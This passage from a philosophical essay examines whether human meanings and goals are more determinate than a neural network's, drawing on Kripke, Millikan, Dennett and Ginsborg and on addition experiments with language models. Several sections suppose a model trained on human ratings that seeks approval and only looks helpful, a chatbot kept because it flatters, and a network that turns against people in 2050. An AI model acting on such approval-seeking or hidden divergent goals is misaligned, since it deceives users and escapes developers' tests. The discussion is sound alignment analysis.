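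Defenders of phenomenal intentionality, the view that experience itself gives some mental states their content, think that Kripke has misdescribed experience. Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject the common view that the felt side of the mind and its content are independent of each other. On their account, when someone sees a blue cup, the experience itself presents a cup to her, without her first having a meaningless blue sensation and then interpreting it. They say the same about thoughts. A person may hear "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as a remark about relatives who visit and then as a remark about going to see them. The sound is the same both times, but Horgan and Tienson say that the whole experience is different. This extra element of experience, beyond sensations, images and emotions, is called cognitive phenomenology.

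Horgan and Tienson conclude that what it is like to think a thought can be enough to fix its content. On their view, if you have the experience of believing that a picture is hanging crooked on the wall behind you, then you believe it, and so would a brain in a vat that had the same experience. With George Graham, they also apply this to Quine's example, saying that what it is like to think "Lo, a rabbit" differs from what it is like to think "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts".

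### Does the answer to Kripke work?

Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, sets out the argument from determinacy in steps, which we can shorten to four:

1. There are generally determinate facts about what we believe and mean.
2. Quine and Kripke are right that the physical facts do not fix them.
3. If the physical facts do not fix them, only cognitive phenomenology could.
4. So cognitive phenomenology fixes them.

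Pautz rejects the argument and raises doubts about every premise. The second premise requires every physical account of meaning to fail, including Lewis's appeal to natural properties, but the argument's defenders have not examined each account. The third premise leaves out two rival views, that facts about content are primitive and Pautz's own view that sensory experience, together with facts about how our mental states work, makes our thoughts determinate.

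Pautz tests whether cognitive phenomenology is needed by imagining people who lack it but are exactly like us in their bodies, behaviour and sensations. One of them has hunger pangs and pictures food. The sentence "food would be good" runs through his head, and he understands it as well as we do. It would be strange to deny that he wants food.

This case also causes trouble for the first premise. Horgan and Graham say it is just obvious that content is generally determinate. The imagined people would say the same just as sincerely, but on Horgan and Graham's theory they would be wrong, since they lack the experience that makes content determinate. If introspection could mislead them about this, it is hard to see why we should trust it on such a theoretical question in our own case.

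The defenders are right that Kripke can't simply assume all experience is like a tingle. But even if an experience has built-in content, we still need to know why that content is *plus* and not *quus*. The philosopher Galen Strawson, whom Pautz quotes, asks how experience could make content determinate and answers "It just can." Pautz complains that other defenders offer little more than this.

There are a few ways to say more, and Pautz argues that each has a drawback. Suppose the experience of thinking that two plus two is four is simply a brain state. Then that state would be enough for the thought, even in a brain where it had no connection with counting, seeing groups of things or saying numbers. Pautz finds it absurd that isolated neural activity would be a belief about arithmetic. It would also be a brute fact that the state corresponded to addition rather than some quus-like function,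 so the puzzle would have no interesting solution.

If the experience instead consists in how the brain state relates to behaviour and surroundings, the theory faces the same problems as other theories that rely on such relations, including the objection from finitude. A defender might also say that the experience is irreducible and has its content by its nature. Pautz thinks that most defenders really hold this view. But it is a version of the proposal that meaning is a primitive state, with the added claim that we can feel ourselves to be in that state.

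We may not be able to feel the difference between meaning plus and meaning quus. Anyone who now knows the definition of "quus" can try thinking "two plus two is four" and then "two quus two is four". The second thought may seem different, but perhaps only because it contains an odd word and brings the number 57 to mind. The woman who had never heard of quus had nothing to compare. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, raise a similar doubt in general terms. The theory requires experience and content to vary together, and they argue that its defenders have not shown this. They see particular reason to doubt it for mental states other than perception.

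The theory is also more limited than its examples suggest. Most of its defenders think that experience depends only on what happens inside a person. If so, two people could have the same experience but be thinking about different things, because one lives among rabbits and the other among animals that merely look like them. So experience alone can't determine that a thought is about rabbits, or about a particular river. Similarly, the nurse's wish that the patient in bed four recover is about him partly because of where she is and whom she has met. Defenders usually accept this limit, and claim only that experience fixes the part of a thought's content that the two people in the rabbit example would share.

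### Knowing what one intends

Wright has a different reply to the sceptic, which gives the person authority over her own mind without relying on any special feeling. The sceptic asks the woman to work out what she meant by "plus" from other facts about her. Wright applies the same demand to perception. Suppose she says she saw rain yesterday, and a sceptic won't let her rely on her memory of seeing it. She may mention only how things seem to her now, the damp ground and the weather report in the newspaper, all of which are consistent with her not having seen any rain. By the sceptic's reasoning, there would be no fact about what she saw yesterday, and so none about what anyone ever sees.

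She doesn't have to infer what she saw. The demand is fair for meaning only if people have to infer what they mean, and Wright thinks our ordinary idea of intention suggests that they don't. For example, a landowner may intend to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land. His intention covers an unlimited number of possible trespassers, though he hasn't thought about each of them. He knows what he intends without studying the words that go through his head, and that is how he can recognise them as a correct statement of his intention.

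If that is right, it stops the regress of interpretations. Any sentence the woman uses to say what she meant can have a quus-like reading, but her knowledge of what she meant does not depend on that sentence. Intentions of this kind are also more like goals than passing experiences are, because someone can have an intention for years and act on it without thinking about it.

Wright is describing the ordinary notion of intention, and he allows that it could turn out to be incoherent. He claims that the sceptic has given no argument against it. In a later work quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says we still need to explain how people can speak with effortless authority about states that have no distinctive feel, even though what they do in situations they have never considered can prove them wrong. Until someone explains this, we can't say whether a network could have the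 same authority. Today's language models will state their intentions when asked. We need experiments to find out how accurate such reports are in people and in networks, and a later section takes up this question.

### Ross's argument that thinking is not wholly physical

The American philosopher James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, accepts much of what Kripke's sceptic says about machines and concludes that people are not just machines. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, defends the argument and states it in three lines:

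1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring and reasoning from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". It is determinate if it has one definite form that excludes incompatible ones. Ross defends the first premise by appeal to logic. Reasoning is valid only if no reasoning of the same form could lead from truths to a falsehood. If nothing settled whether a person's reasoning had a valid form or one that sometimes fails, there would be no real difference between valid and invalid reasoning. Similarly, when someone adds 11 and 11, she is doing something that would have given 44 for 22 and 22 if she made no mistake. Ross holds that the whole function is present in the single case, even though some sums are too long for her to finish.

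Ross relies on Goodman and Kripke for the second premise. He describes a function that gives the sum of two numbers for 10^40 years, and after that gives the sum plus one. As with nultiplication, no machine is likely to last long enough to show whether it computes this function or addition. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross, who says that machines add "the way puppets walk", thinks the sceptic should have concluded that the machine does not add, because a process that really was addition would exclude the other function.

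Someone who accepts the parity claim will answer that people only simulate addition too. Feser (2013) reports a similar charge from a critic named Oerter, who thinks Ross is inconsistent about Hilda, a human being who can add. Her brain is as physical as a calculator, so if physical facts don't determine what the calculator is doing, they don't seem to determine what Hilda is doing either. Ross would agree, but say that there is more to Hilda's thinking than the physical facts. He argues that to deny that anyone really adds, you must have addition itself in mind and not some rival function, so you are already thinking in the definite way you say is impossible.

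This is a good reply to someone who denies that any thought is determinate, but it supports only the first premise, which we could just as well use against the second. If some thinking is determinate, and thinking is something brains do, then some physical processes are determinate and the sceptic has made a mistake somewhere. To prefer Ross's conclusion, we need to be more confident that every physical answer to the sceptic fails than that thinking is physical. Ross allows that benzene rings and carbon crystals have definite physical structures, but says they differ from addition because a description of them has to mention what they are made of. If Lewis is right that some properties and functions are more natural than others, this difference may not matter.

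It is also unclear how an immaterial process would help. The sceptic can ask what makes an immaterial state a grasp of addition, just as he did about abstract meanings. Ross's statement that the function is wholly present in a person's thinking does not explain how it comes to be there.

### From passing thoughts to lasting values

Alignment mostly concerns what people want over months and years, and experience is a poor guide to that. When the nurse is asleep, she still wants her patients to recover, even though she isn't consciously thinking about them. Pautz notes that the theory of phenomenal intentionality applies only to conscious, occurrent beliefs and desires, and that its defenders need another account of other beliefs and desires.

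They could say that she has the lasting desire because she is disposed to have the conscious one when the subject comes up. But then they need to decide which of her conscious desires count. On Monday she wants to help everyone on the ward, and by Friday night she may want only to go home. As with Warren's normal situations, we need a reason to think that the desires she has when rested show what she values. And if her desires changed in 2050, we would still have to decide whether she had lost her old goal or had always had a goal with a date in it.

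The theory would still show that not every human desire is indeterminate. If the nurse consciously thinks that she wants to help people always, and her experience gives "always" its ordinary content, then at that moment she has at least one desire that excludes the date.

Ross tries to extend his argument to hoping, wanting and intending, but admits that this is harder to make convincing. To want something, he says, is to do what someone else might also have done in other circumstances, so wanting has a general form just as adding does. But his best reason for thinking that formal thought is determinate was that valid reasoning would otherwise be impossible. No similar problem arises if the nurse's wish to help does not settle whether she should tell a comforting lie.

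### Networks with and without experience

If experience fixes the content of thoughts and desires, then a neural network with the right kind of experiences would have thoughts and desires as determinate as ours. Only systems without experience would lack this source of content. Philosophers and scientists dispute whether any existing AI system has experience, and they have no agreed test for it. A language model's statements about its own experience are weak evidence, since it learned to talk about experience from people.

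Searle would not count a network as conscious merely because it simulates thinking. He writes that a simulation of thinking does not think, just as a computer simulation of digestion does not digest anything. But he says that the brain is a machine, and that in principle we could build a conscious machine from nonbiological materials. It would need whatever causal powers allow the brain to produce consciousness, just as an aeroplane needs a bird's power to overcome gravity but not its feathers.

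Ross's argument is stricter, because it excludes anything wholly physical, whatever it is made of. He has no doubt that what happens in a computer is entirely physical. But he also thinks that human thought may need a physical medium, and from the outside a brain looks as physical as a computer. He is sure that people are different because he is sure that they add, so to apply his argument to a network, we would first have to know that the network does not add.

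## Does evolution give people definite purposes that training does not give networks?

Ross thinks no physical fact could make a brain's activity count as addition rather than some rival function. But physical things can have purposes. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, and biologists say only the pumping is its purpose. People have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made noise. If brains have purposes for the same reason, their history might determine what people mean and want, even if nothing in their present state does.

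The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, uses purposes of this kind to answer Kripke's sceptic, who demands a fact about what the woman should answer. Millikan proposes that to mean addition is to have the purpose of adding, so a wrong answer fails to achieve that purpose. Putting the purpose into words would restart the regress, because those words would need interpreting too. Millikan therefore argues that people's most basic purposes are biological, like the heart's, and that people have never expressed them, even to themselves.

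### Hoverflies and quoverflies

Millikan's main example is a fly. Male hoverflies spend much of the day hovering in one place, ready to dart after any female that passes. A male doesn't fly straight at her. He turns and accelerates along a line that will intercept her, and the biologists Collett and Land worked out the rule for his turn. If her image is *a* degrees from the centre of his retina and is moving across it at *v* degrees per second, then:

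> turn = a − v/10 ± 180

For an image at 60 degrees that moves at 100 degrees per second, this gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he turns through 130 degrees (the minus sign gives the direction). A mechanism makes him turn this way, though he surely doesn't do the sum. He has this mechanism because turning this way brought his ancestors to females.

Now suppose that no female in history ever produced an image moving clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Every successful chase then also fits what Millikan calls the quoverfly rule, which tells the fly to do nothing at those speeds and to follow the formula at all others. Although both rules fit his ancestors' behaviour, Millikan thinks that only the formula explains their success. They caught females because they turned as it requires, and an exception for speeds that never occurred contributed nothing. Similarly, Millikan's coat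 is red and has a fur lining, but only the lining explains why it keeps her warm.

Millikan's answer allows a behaviour to be an error even when every fly does it. Suppose that all normal hoverflies have a blind spot for images at exactly those speeds, and stay where they are. Their behaviour fits the quoverfly rule perfectly. But no fly ever found a mate by staying still, so on Millikan's account a fly that stays still is failing in its purpose. A blind male also has the purpose of intercepting females, though he has no disposition to do so. If the wind happens to turn a fly to the correct angle, he has matched the rule without following it. Failure can even be the usual outcome, as it is for sperm, very few of which reach an egg.

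Theories based on dispositions lacked this, but it requires the exception in the quoverfly rule to be a real complication, not just something that sounds complicated in English. Millikan admits that she assumes a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones such as grue. Lewis makes the same assumption, so anyone who rejects his answer to the sceptic for that reason should reject hers too.

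Naturalness also leaves some choices open. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about a frog that snaps at flies. If every fly near the frog is a small, dark, flying thing, and nothing else nearby is, then a frog that snaps at flies will eat the same things as a frog that snaps at small, dark, flying things. Millikan could reply that the frog's ancestors survived because flies are nourishing, not because they are dark. But this reply supports "food" at least as well as "fly", and neither is a strange category like grue.

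### Purposes that an animal learns

Evolution didn't prepare anyone specifically for school arithmetic, so Millikan has to explain how learning can create purposes. If a rat falls ill within a few hours of eating something, it avoids that taste from then on. A rat that falls ill after eating soap therefore acquires the purpose of avoiding whatever tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. A circus poodle that rides a bicycle for its dinner is doing something none of its ancestors did, but it learned to do so through the same general mechanisms that got its ancestors their dinners.

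A learned purpose may do the animal no good. The soap may have been harmless, and an infection may have caused the illness. A rat that learns in this way to avoid corn will starve if there is nothing else to eat. It succeeds in avoiding corn but defeats the purpose of avoiding poison, which is to stay alive.

Millikan extends this to the word "plus". The woman's meaning depends on her schooling and on the general mechanisms by which human beings form concepts, which Millikan leaves to psychologists to identify. She answers the question of how we know that these mechanisms lead to plus and not quus by saying that if we all meant quus, "plus" would mean quus, and we would say so with the words "we all mean plus". This is true, but it doesn't tell us which function we mean. Her argument about the coat is more helpful. A special clause for numbers of 57 or more, which the woman has never met,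 does nothing to explain how she learned to add.

A theory that bases purposes on history has trouble with anything that has no such history. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature that forms by chance and matches a living person molecule for molecule. It would talk just as he does, but it has no ancestors, so on this theory it would have no purposes and its words would mean nothing. Cappelen and Dever call this arguably a bad result. It would be equally odd if a trained network had goals but an exact copy that formed by accident had none.

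### A coin machine goes to Panama

If people get their purposes from selection, they may be more like machines than they think. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) begins with an American-made drinks machine. When someone puts in a quarter, the machine goes into an internal state and accepts the coin. We can say that this state means "this is a quarter", and that the machine makes a mistake when a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state. But the machine counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of both quarters and discs, because that is what its makers and owners want it for.

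Someone now ships the machine to Panama, where it accepts the quarter-balboas issued between 1966 and 1984 because they have the same weight, size and metal as American quarters. Dennett says that if the local Pepsi-Cola dealer chose the machine for this ability, its state means "this is a quarter-balboa" from the first coin onwards, and an American quarter is now a false coin. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its state means nothing when it accepts the first coin there, though someone may soon find a use for it. Nothing inside the machine has changed in either case. Dennett thinks that once we know this history, there is no further fact about what the state really means.

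Few philosophers would object to this account of a drinks machine, but many deny that it applies to people. They distinguish original from derived intentionality. Intentionality is being about something, and it is derived if it comes from someone else's purposes. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) cites Searle's example of a French sentence that means "I am very thirsty". The sentence means this only because of how French speakers use it, whereas a thirsty person's desire for a drink is about drinking without anyone having given it that meaning. When Dennett proposed to discuss the drinks machine, Fodor told him that it was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality.

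Dennett imagines a man called Jones, who has seen many horses. Someone takes him to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. When Jones sees one, either he wrongly thinks it is a horse or he rightly thinks it is a schmorse. Philosophers who believe in original intentionality expect a fact about Jones's mind to settle which, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett would say the same about Jones as he says about the drinks machine.

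### The robot and its sleeping owner

To make this easier to accept, Dennett asks you to suppose that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. A capsule can keep you alive but unconscious until 2401, as long as it has power and protection. A fixed building can't move if someone decides to put a road through it, so you build a giant robot and climb inside. The robot has to find energy, notice danger, and compete or cooperate with other people's robots. Because you will be asleep, it must make its own plans. Some may take a century to carry out, and some may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade yours to give up its mission.

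If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot's plans are about things only because you wanted to stay alive. Dennett replies that if the robot's purposes are derived because it exists to preserve you, ours are derived too, because we exist to preserve our genes. He takes this view of living things as survival machines for their genes from the biologist Richard Dawkins. We can ignore our genes' interests and follow our own, but the robot can do the same with yours. According to Nanay (2006), the more usual reply on behalf of computers is that their intentionality isn't derived at all.

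The comparison is inexact because you designed the robot, while natural selection has no foresight. Dennett accepts this and thinks it makes our purposes less definite, if anything. You could have left a note saying what the robot was for, but nobody left one about us. The panda's thumb, for example, began as a wrist bone and now helps the animal grip. If two accounts of what such a part is for are equally good, Dennett says, no fact makes one of them right. And if the content of our thoughts depends on purposes, it will be indeterminate in the same cases.

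Dennett imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes. The gas has always been methane, but the tribe knows no chemistry. One day they come across acetylene and call it "glug" too. It isn't clear whether this is a mistake, because methane is a natural kind, but so is the wider class of hydrocarbon gases, which includes acetylene. Dennett thinks that until they learn some chemistry, nothing settles which of the two they meant. This is much less indeterminacy than Kripke's sceptic claims to find, since both candidates are sensible and we can dismiss strange ones such as "methane until 2050 and acetylene afterwards".

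Searle could reply that the origin of an ability doesn't decide whether it is genuine. Evolution gave us stomachs, and we really digest our food. This is a fair answer to Dennett, but a robot's defender can likewise say that the robot really plans, even though it was built to. To distinguish people from robots, Searle has to appeal to consciousness and the causal powers of brains.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever argue that people borrow much of the content of their thoughts and perceptions. Alex can think that quarks come in three colours only because she learned those words from other people. Even what she sees has content partly because evolution selected her visual system to represent certain things. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the case for intrinsic intentionality, Searle's term for content that isn't borrowed, is just as strong for language models as for us. They show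 that borrowed content can be real, but they defend the separate claim that language models have beliefs mainly by pointing to what the models can do, such as answer our questions.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Dennett built his robot from scratch, whereas engineers train a neural network, and the American philosopher Fred Dretske thought this difference could matter. Although he agreed with Searle about the computers of the 1980s, he told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, but could not have it when first made. If an internal state comes to guide behaviour because of what it has indicated in the past, it has a function that no designer assigned.

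Fodor objected that this theory needs a sharp line between the period in which a state is acquiring its meaning and the period in which it can be wrong. No definite moment marks the end of an animal's learning period. But engineers stop adjusting a network's weights at a definite time, so on this point the theory suits networks better than animals.

Training isn't natural selection, since it adjusts a single network that has no offspring. Millikan defines biological purposes by what helped ancestors to multiply, so the network's weights don't have such purposes directly. But a rat that gets sick from one meal acquires the purpose of avoiding that food, without multiplying, because it has a mechanism for learning from illness. The training procedure plays a similar part in a network. Engineers use it because it has worked before, so a follower of Millikan could trace the network's purposes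 back to the engineers' purposes, and those back to evolution.

In their earlier book, Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of an AI system's purposes: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. They don't choose among these sources, which can give the same system different purposes. For example, someone might design a chatbot to inform people, but it might stay in use only because it flatters them.

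Cappelen and Dever argue against the view that a network's goal is simply whatever training scored. In their example, a bank trains a program to assess loans, and the program first learns to predict which borrowers will default. The programmer then scores each decision by how much money it costs the bank, and the program's predictions of who will default become less accurate. These errors may not be mistakes, because the program may now be detecting costly defaults instead. Finally, the programmer scores it by the financial health of the whole bank. Profits rise, but nobody knows what the program is detecting.

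If the bank asked a human adviser what he looks for in an application, and he said he looks for loans that will improve the bank's health, we would think he was hiding something. He must be looking for some particular feature of the applications, and the bank's health is his reason for looking for it. Cappelen and Dever think the same is true of the program. The score explains why it has the content it has, but is not itself the content. Millikan would add that a system can have the purpose of finding that feature and also the purpose of improving the bank's health, just as the hoverfly has the purposes of turning by the formula and catching females.

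We know far more about how a network was trained than about how we evolved. Nervous systems evolved over hundreds of millions of years and left no record of which ancestors survived or why. A training run may last weeks or months, and engineers can store the examples and the changes to the weights. They can also train a second network without some of the examples. This evidence helps answer Millikan's question about what explains success. If a second network does just as well when trained on the same text with every date removed, dates don't explain the first network's success. The evidence won't satisfy the sceptic, though, because even a complete record is finite.

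Engineers also write down how they score a network, whereas "reproductive success" is a description that biologists arrived at long afterwards. But a written score can reward the wrong thing. Suppose people rate a language model's answers, and training pushes the ratings up. People usually approve of helpful answers, but an answer that only looks helpful changes the weights just as much as one that really helps. A frog will swallow a lead pellet but can't live on it, so food explains its ancestors' survival better than dark specks do. Similarly, approval explains the model's weights better than helpfulness does.

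Having designers who wanted it to be helpful doesn't make the model's purpose more definite than ours, even though people have no designers whose intentions could count. The maker of the machine in Panama intended it for quarters, but that intention stopped mattering once someone chose the machine for something else. If the designers wanted the model to be helpful but the training rewarded approval, the model has two possible purposes, and we need a reason to prefer one.

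Even if Millikan's theory gives a network a definite purpose, that wouldn't make the network safe. The appeal to designers' intentions has the same weakness. If dates played no part in its success during training, a network that turns against people in 2050 is failing in its purpose, like a hoverfly with a blind spot, but it does as much harm as it would if turning against them were its purpose.

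### What people want and what evolution favoured

People who worry about AI often cite human evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left more descendants, yet most people want food, sex, friendship and respect rather than as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. Similarly, developers might train a network to score well on some measure and end up with one that has a different goal, which happened to go with high scores during training.

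Cappelen and Dever used the imaginary case of the bank to argue that a criterion can shape a system without becoming its goal, and this is a real example. One example is enough to establish that this can happen, but not how often it does or how far the resulting goal will be from the criterion.

The analogy also assumes there is a fact about what people want. People who use contraception know what it does and are usually pleased when it works. This is good ordinary evidence against the view that they really want descendants and use contraception by mistake, as a hoverfly pursues a pebble by mistake. Millikan can also explain how our wants differ from what evolution favoured. A taste for sweet things is a desire for sweet things, even if it spread because they were nourishing. But anyone who thinks human goals are completely indeterminate can't use the analogy, because it requires a definite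 human goal to contrast with reproduction.

Evolution changes genes, which build a brain that goes on learning for decades, while training directly changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour. So what a person learns in one lifetime may be a better comparison for training, and the gap between criterion and goal may be smaller there. But it wouldn't disappear, since the rat that starves when corn is the only food available also learned to refuse corn within its lifetime.

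Developers can also test a network and change the score or the examples if they dislike the results. Natural selection can't look ahead like this, and modern contraception spread too quickly for selection to have had much effect yet. But this advantage depends on developers noticing the problem, and a network whose goal is approval will do well on most tests, because the people judging them are the ones it is trying to please.

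We can also exaggerate how far human desires have diverged from reproduction. Many people want children and love the ones they have, and the species has reproduced successfully enough to number more than eight billion. For most of human history, wanting sex led to children whether or not anyone wanted them, and this changed on a large scale only when people could easily prevent pregnancy. If changed circumstances caused most of the divergence, the risk with a network depends on how much its circumstances change after training, which we can't learn from human evolution.

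## Do people extend rules in more similar ways than networks do?

Almost everyone who learns to add 2 writes 1002 after 1000, without first refuting the sceptic who says no fact settles which rule they are following. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who writes 1004 instead, but teachers never meet such a pupil. So even if the sceptic is right, people may extend the same examples in more similar ways than networks do, and researchers can at least measure whether they do.

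### Agreement in judgement

Wittgenstein thought that people could not have a language without this kind of agreement. In *Philosophical Investigations* he points out that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule. He also compares speaking with measuring. If two carpenters shared a definition of the metre but kept getting very different results for the same table, we wouldn't say they were measuring it. Similarly, people who want to communicate must agree in many of their judgements as well as in their definitions. They must mostly call the same things green and get the same answers to simple sums.

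An imaginary critic asks whether this means that human agreement decides what is true. Wittgenstein replies that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement in "form of life", not in opinions. He never defines the phrase, but it seems to cover natural reactions, such as looking where someone points, along with customs and training. On this view, people must broadly agree about how to go on for there to be a practice of adding in which an answer can be right or wrong, but their agreement doesn't make 125 the right answer.

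Kripke bases his response to the sceptic on this agreement. He concedes that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means addition, and asks instead when other people may say that she does. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he answers that her sums must agree with the community's "in enough cases, especially the simple ones". Her wrong answers must also look like slips in the usual procedure, rather than bizarre answers like 5. Kripke calls this a sceptical solution because it explains how we can keep talking about meaning without the fact the sceptic asked for.

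A network that gets simple sums right and makes the sort of mistakes people make would seem to pass this test. But if a company runs a million copies of one network, and each copy always picks the most probable token, they should all give the same answer to the same question. We learn no more from their agreement than from one copy's answer. Wittgenstein makes fun of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its reports are true. Agreement among people is more informative because they learned from different teachers and can correct one another.

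### A child who counts by twos

Kripke appeals to the community and finds nothing in the woman herself that makes 125 the right way to go on. The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg thinks something in the woman does. Ginsborg's *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules* (2011) describes a child who learns to count by twos as she learned to count by ones, by listening to other people and copying them. She reaches 40 and says 42, although she doesn't remember hearing 42 after 40. If we ask whether she should have said 43, she is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next. She may not understand "What is 40 plus 2?", so she doesn't seem to be applying a rule she already knows. Ginsborg thinks the child simply takes 42 to fit the numbers she has said so far. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity, a sense of what one ought to do that doesn't depend on first recognising a rule.

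Ginsborg compares the child with a parrot whose trainer teaches it to say "green" using objects that happen to be opaque and inedible as well as green. The parrot then says "green" when it sees a green apple or a translucent green cup. The training alone didn't determine this, because it fitted "green and inedible" just as well. The parrot has an innate tendency to generalise by colour, and so do we. Ginsborg says that without explicit instructions, no amount of training could get a normal child to exclude green spoons from "green" and include blue ones.

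The child says 42 because of a natural tendency of this kind, so her behaviour has the same sort of explanation as the parrot's. Unlike the parrot, she takes her answer to be appropriate. Ginsborg uses this difference to answer the sceptic. The woman means addition if she is disposed to give the sum and, in doing so, to regard it as appropriate given her earlier answers. If she forgets to carry and says 115, we can call it a mistake because she has failed to say what she was disposed to regard as appropriate.

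Suppose another child finds 43 just as natural after 40. Ginsborg says we may still rely on our intuition that 42 fits, even if we can't support it with an argument the other child would accept. This reasonably describes what teachers do, but it won't satisfy the sceptic. Ginsborg also assumes that a theory of dispositions can answer the objections about finitude and error that caused trouble for Warren. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a pattern of answers someone finds appropriate fits more than one interpretation, as any other pattern does.

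Even so, her account is useful for comparing people with networks because it separates training from the tendency to extend that training in a particular way. Networks have such a tendency too, since their architecture and training procedure help determine how they handle cases that their examples leave open. Children share a tendency because they belong to one species, but engineers can change a network's architecture from one version to the next.

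It is harder to say whether a network ever takes an answer to be appropriate. A language model can give 42 a high probability and, if asked, will usually label 43 wrong. But Ginsborg admits that she can't definitively rule out a simpler account of the child, on which the child has only feelings such as pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval. If a child's insistence on 42 doesn't settle whether she takes it to be appropriate, similar outputs from a network don't settle the question for the network either.

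### Who corrects a network?

Parents and teachers correct a child, and other people keep correcting her as an adult. A network gets most of its correction during training, and developers usually freeze its weights afterwards. If a user points out that a language model has misused a word, the model may do better for the rest of the conversation. But because its weights stay the same, it may well repeat the mistake with the next user.

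In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher similarly contrast a speaker, whom an ongoing practice holds to a rule, with a model under test, which faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of people's judgements about particular cases. This is true of a single test but less so of a network's whole history, because users complain, researchers write harder tests, and developers train a new version. The practice therefore continues, although developers often correct a mistake by replacing the network that made it.

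A practice also gives people only limited help. Other people can correct the woman only on sums that somebody has done, so a community can't help with numbers too large for her or anyone else to add.

*Asymmetric Communication* argues that people and today's networks differ in their standing. To take part in a practice of giving reasons, a speaker must be open to challenge and sanction, and must bear the consequences when others stop accepting what he says. The paper treats this standing as a social position, not an ability, so no test of a network's behaviour could show that it has it, and making the network more capable wouldn't provide it. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could. If the paper is right, the difference is important, but it doesn't tell us how people or networks will continue a series, since an apprentice who was never held to account might still write 1002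 after 1000.

Language models learn from human text, which contains an enormous number of sentences in which people call grass green. It also records how people count, apologise and settle arguments. A model trained on this text should pick up much of our agreement in judgement. We can test how much by giving models cases that go beyond their training examples.

### Sums longer than the training sums

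Barman and colleagues did this with addition. They further trained six language models, the largest with about 7 billion weights, on 50,000 sums each. They capped the numbers in these sums at 6 to 30 digits, depending on the model, then tested the models on slightly longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Most digits in training | Correct within that limit | Correct with 1–2 more digits | Correct with 3–4 more digits |
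|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 | 36.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

GPT-2 and OPT never learned to add well. The other four models did much better on sums within the limit, but got few or none of the longer ones right.

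The researchers tried several remedies. For the three smallest models, they replaced the usual way of reading and writing numbers with one that works in columns and starts from the units. Each model then got about 59% of the sums with one or two extra digits right, but less than 2% of those with three or four. For the larger models, they kept the ordinary text and added information about the numbers. This raised Qwen3-0.6B from zero to 73.4% and 10.4% on the two sets of longer sums. Labeling the digits so that the model could line up the columns worked best on the longest sums. Qwen3-0.6B then got 34.2% of them right, although the labels contain no instructions for carrying.

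They also tested whether they could read the last digit of the sum from inside Llama-3.2-1B before it answered. After ordinary training, they could do this only 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With the added information about numbers, this rose to 84.8%. But the model still got only 0.1% of the longest sums right, so having the last digit inside the model was not enough for it to answer correctly.

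As another remedy, the researchers trained small networks on the steps as well as the answers, using a different task. For each number in a list, the network had to output whether all the numbers so far were positive. The training lists had up to 40 numbers. Networks that had learned to write out each step handled longer lists than those that had learned only the answers, but they also failed when the lists got long enough.

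In a further experiment, Barman and colleagues gave larger models a written rule for adding column by column and asked them to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, it recorded steps that lead to 100000 but gave the right answer, 96460, so it clearly got the answer some other way.

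Barman and colleagues say that Kripke's problem of plus and quus predicts a collapse on longer sums. This seems wrong, because the problem predicts no particular pattern of answers. As they point out themselves, a network could pass any finite set of tests and still depart from addition later. And a network that fails on longer sums might still be adding, but badly. The experiments show how these networks extend what they have learned, which is a separate question from what they mean.

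### What would be a fair test for people?

People fail on long sums too, and Barman and colleagues didn't test any people. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, explains that comparing people with machines is difficult because a system's performance on a particular test can differ from its competence, which is what it knows or is able to do. A person may know how to add and still get a sum wrong because she is tired or has no paper. Firestone argues that we should make the same allowance for machines. To compare them fairly, we can give people the limits machines have, give machines the limits people have, or choose a task that suits each of them.

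One of his examples is an image classifier that may confidently label a meaningless pattern as some familiar object. The classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can say that the pattern looks like nothing at all. People did much better than chance when Zhou and Firestone asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. The classifier's answers differed from people's partly because the two were given different questions, so the labels are weaker evidence than they seem that it sees nothing as we do.

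For addition, we can start by asking how quickly accuracy should fall if someone knows the method but is careless. Suppose that a woman makes a mistake in one column out of every 50, and that her mistakes are independent of each other. Her chances of getting a whole sum right are then:

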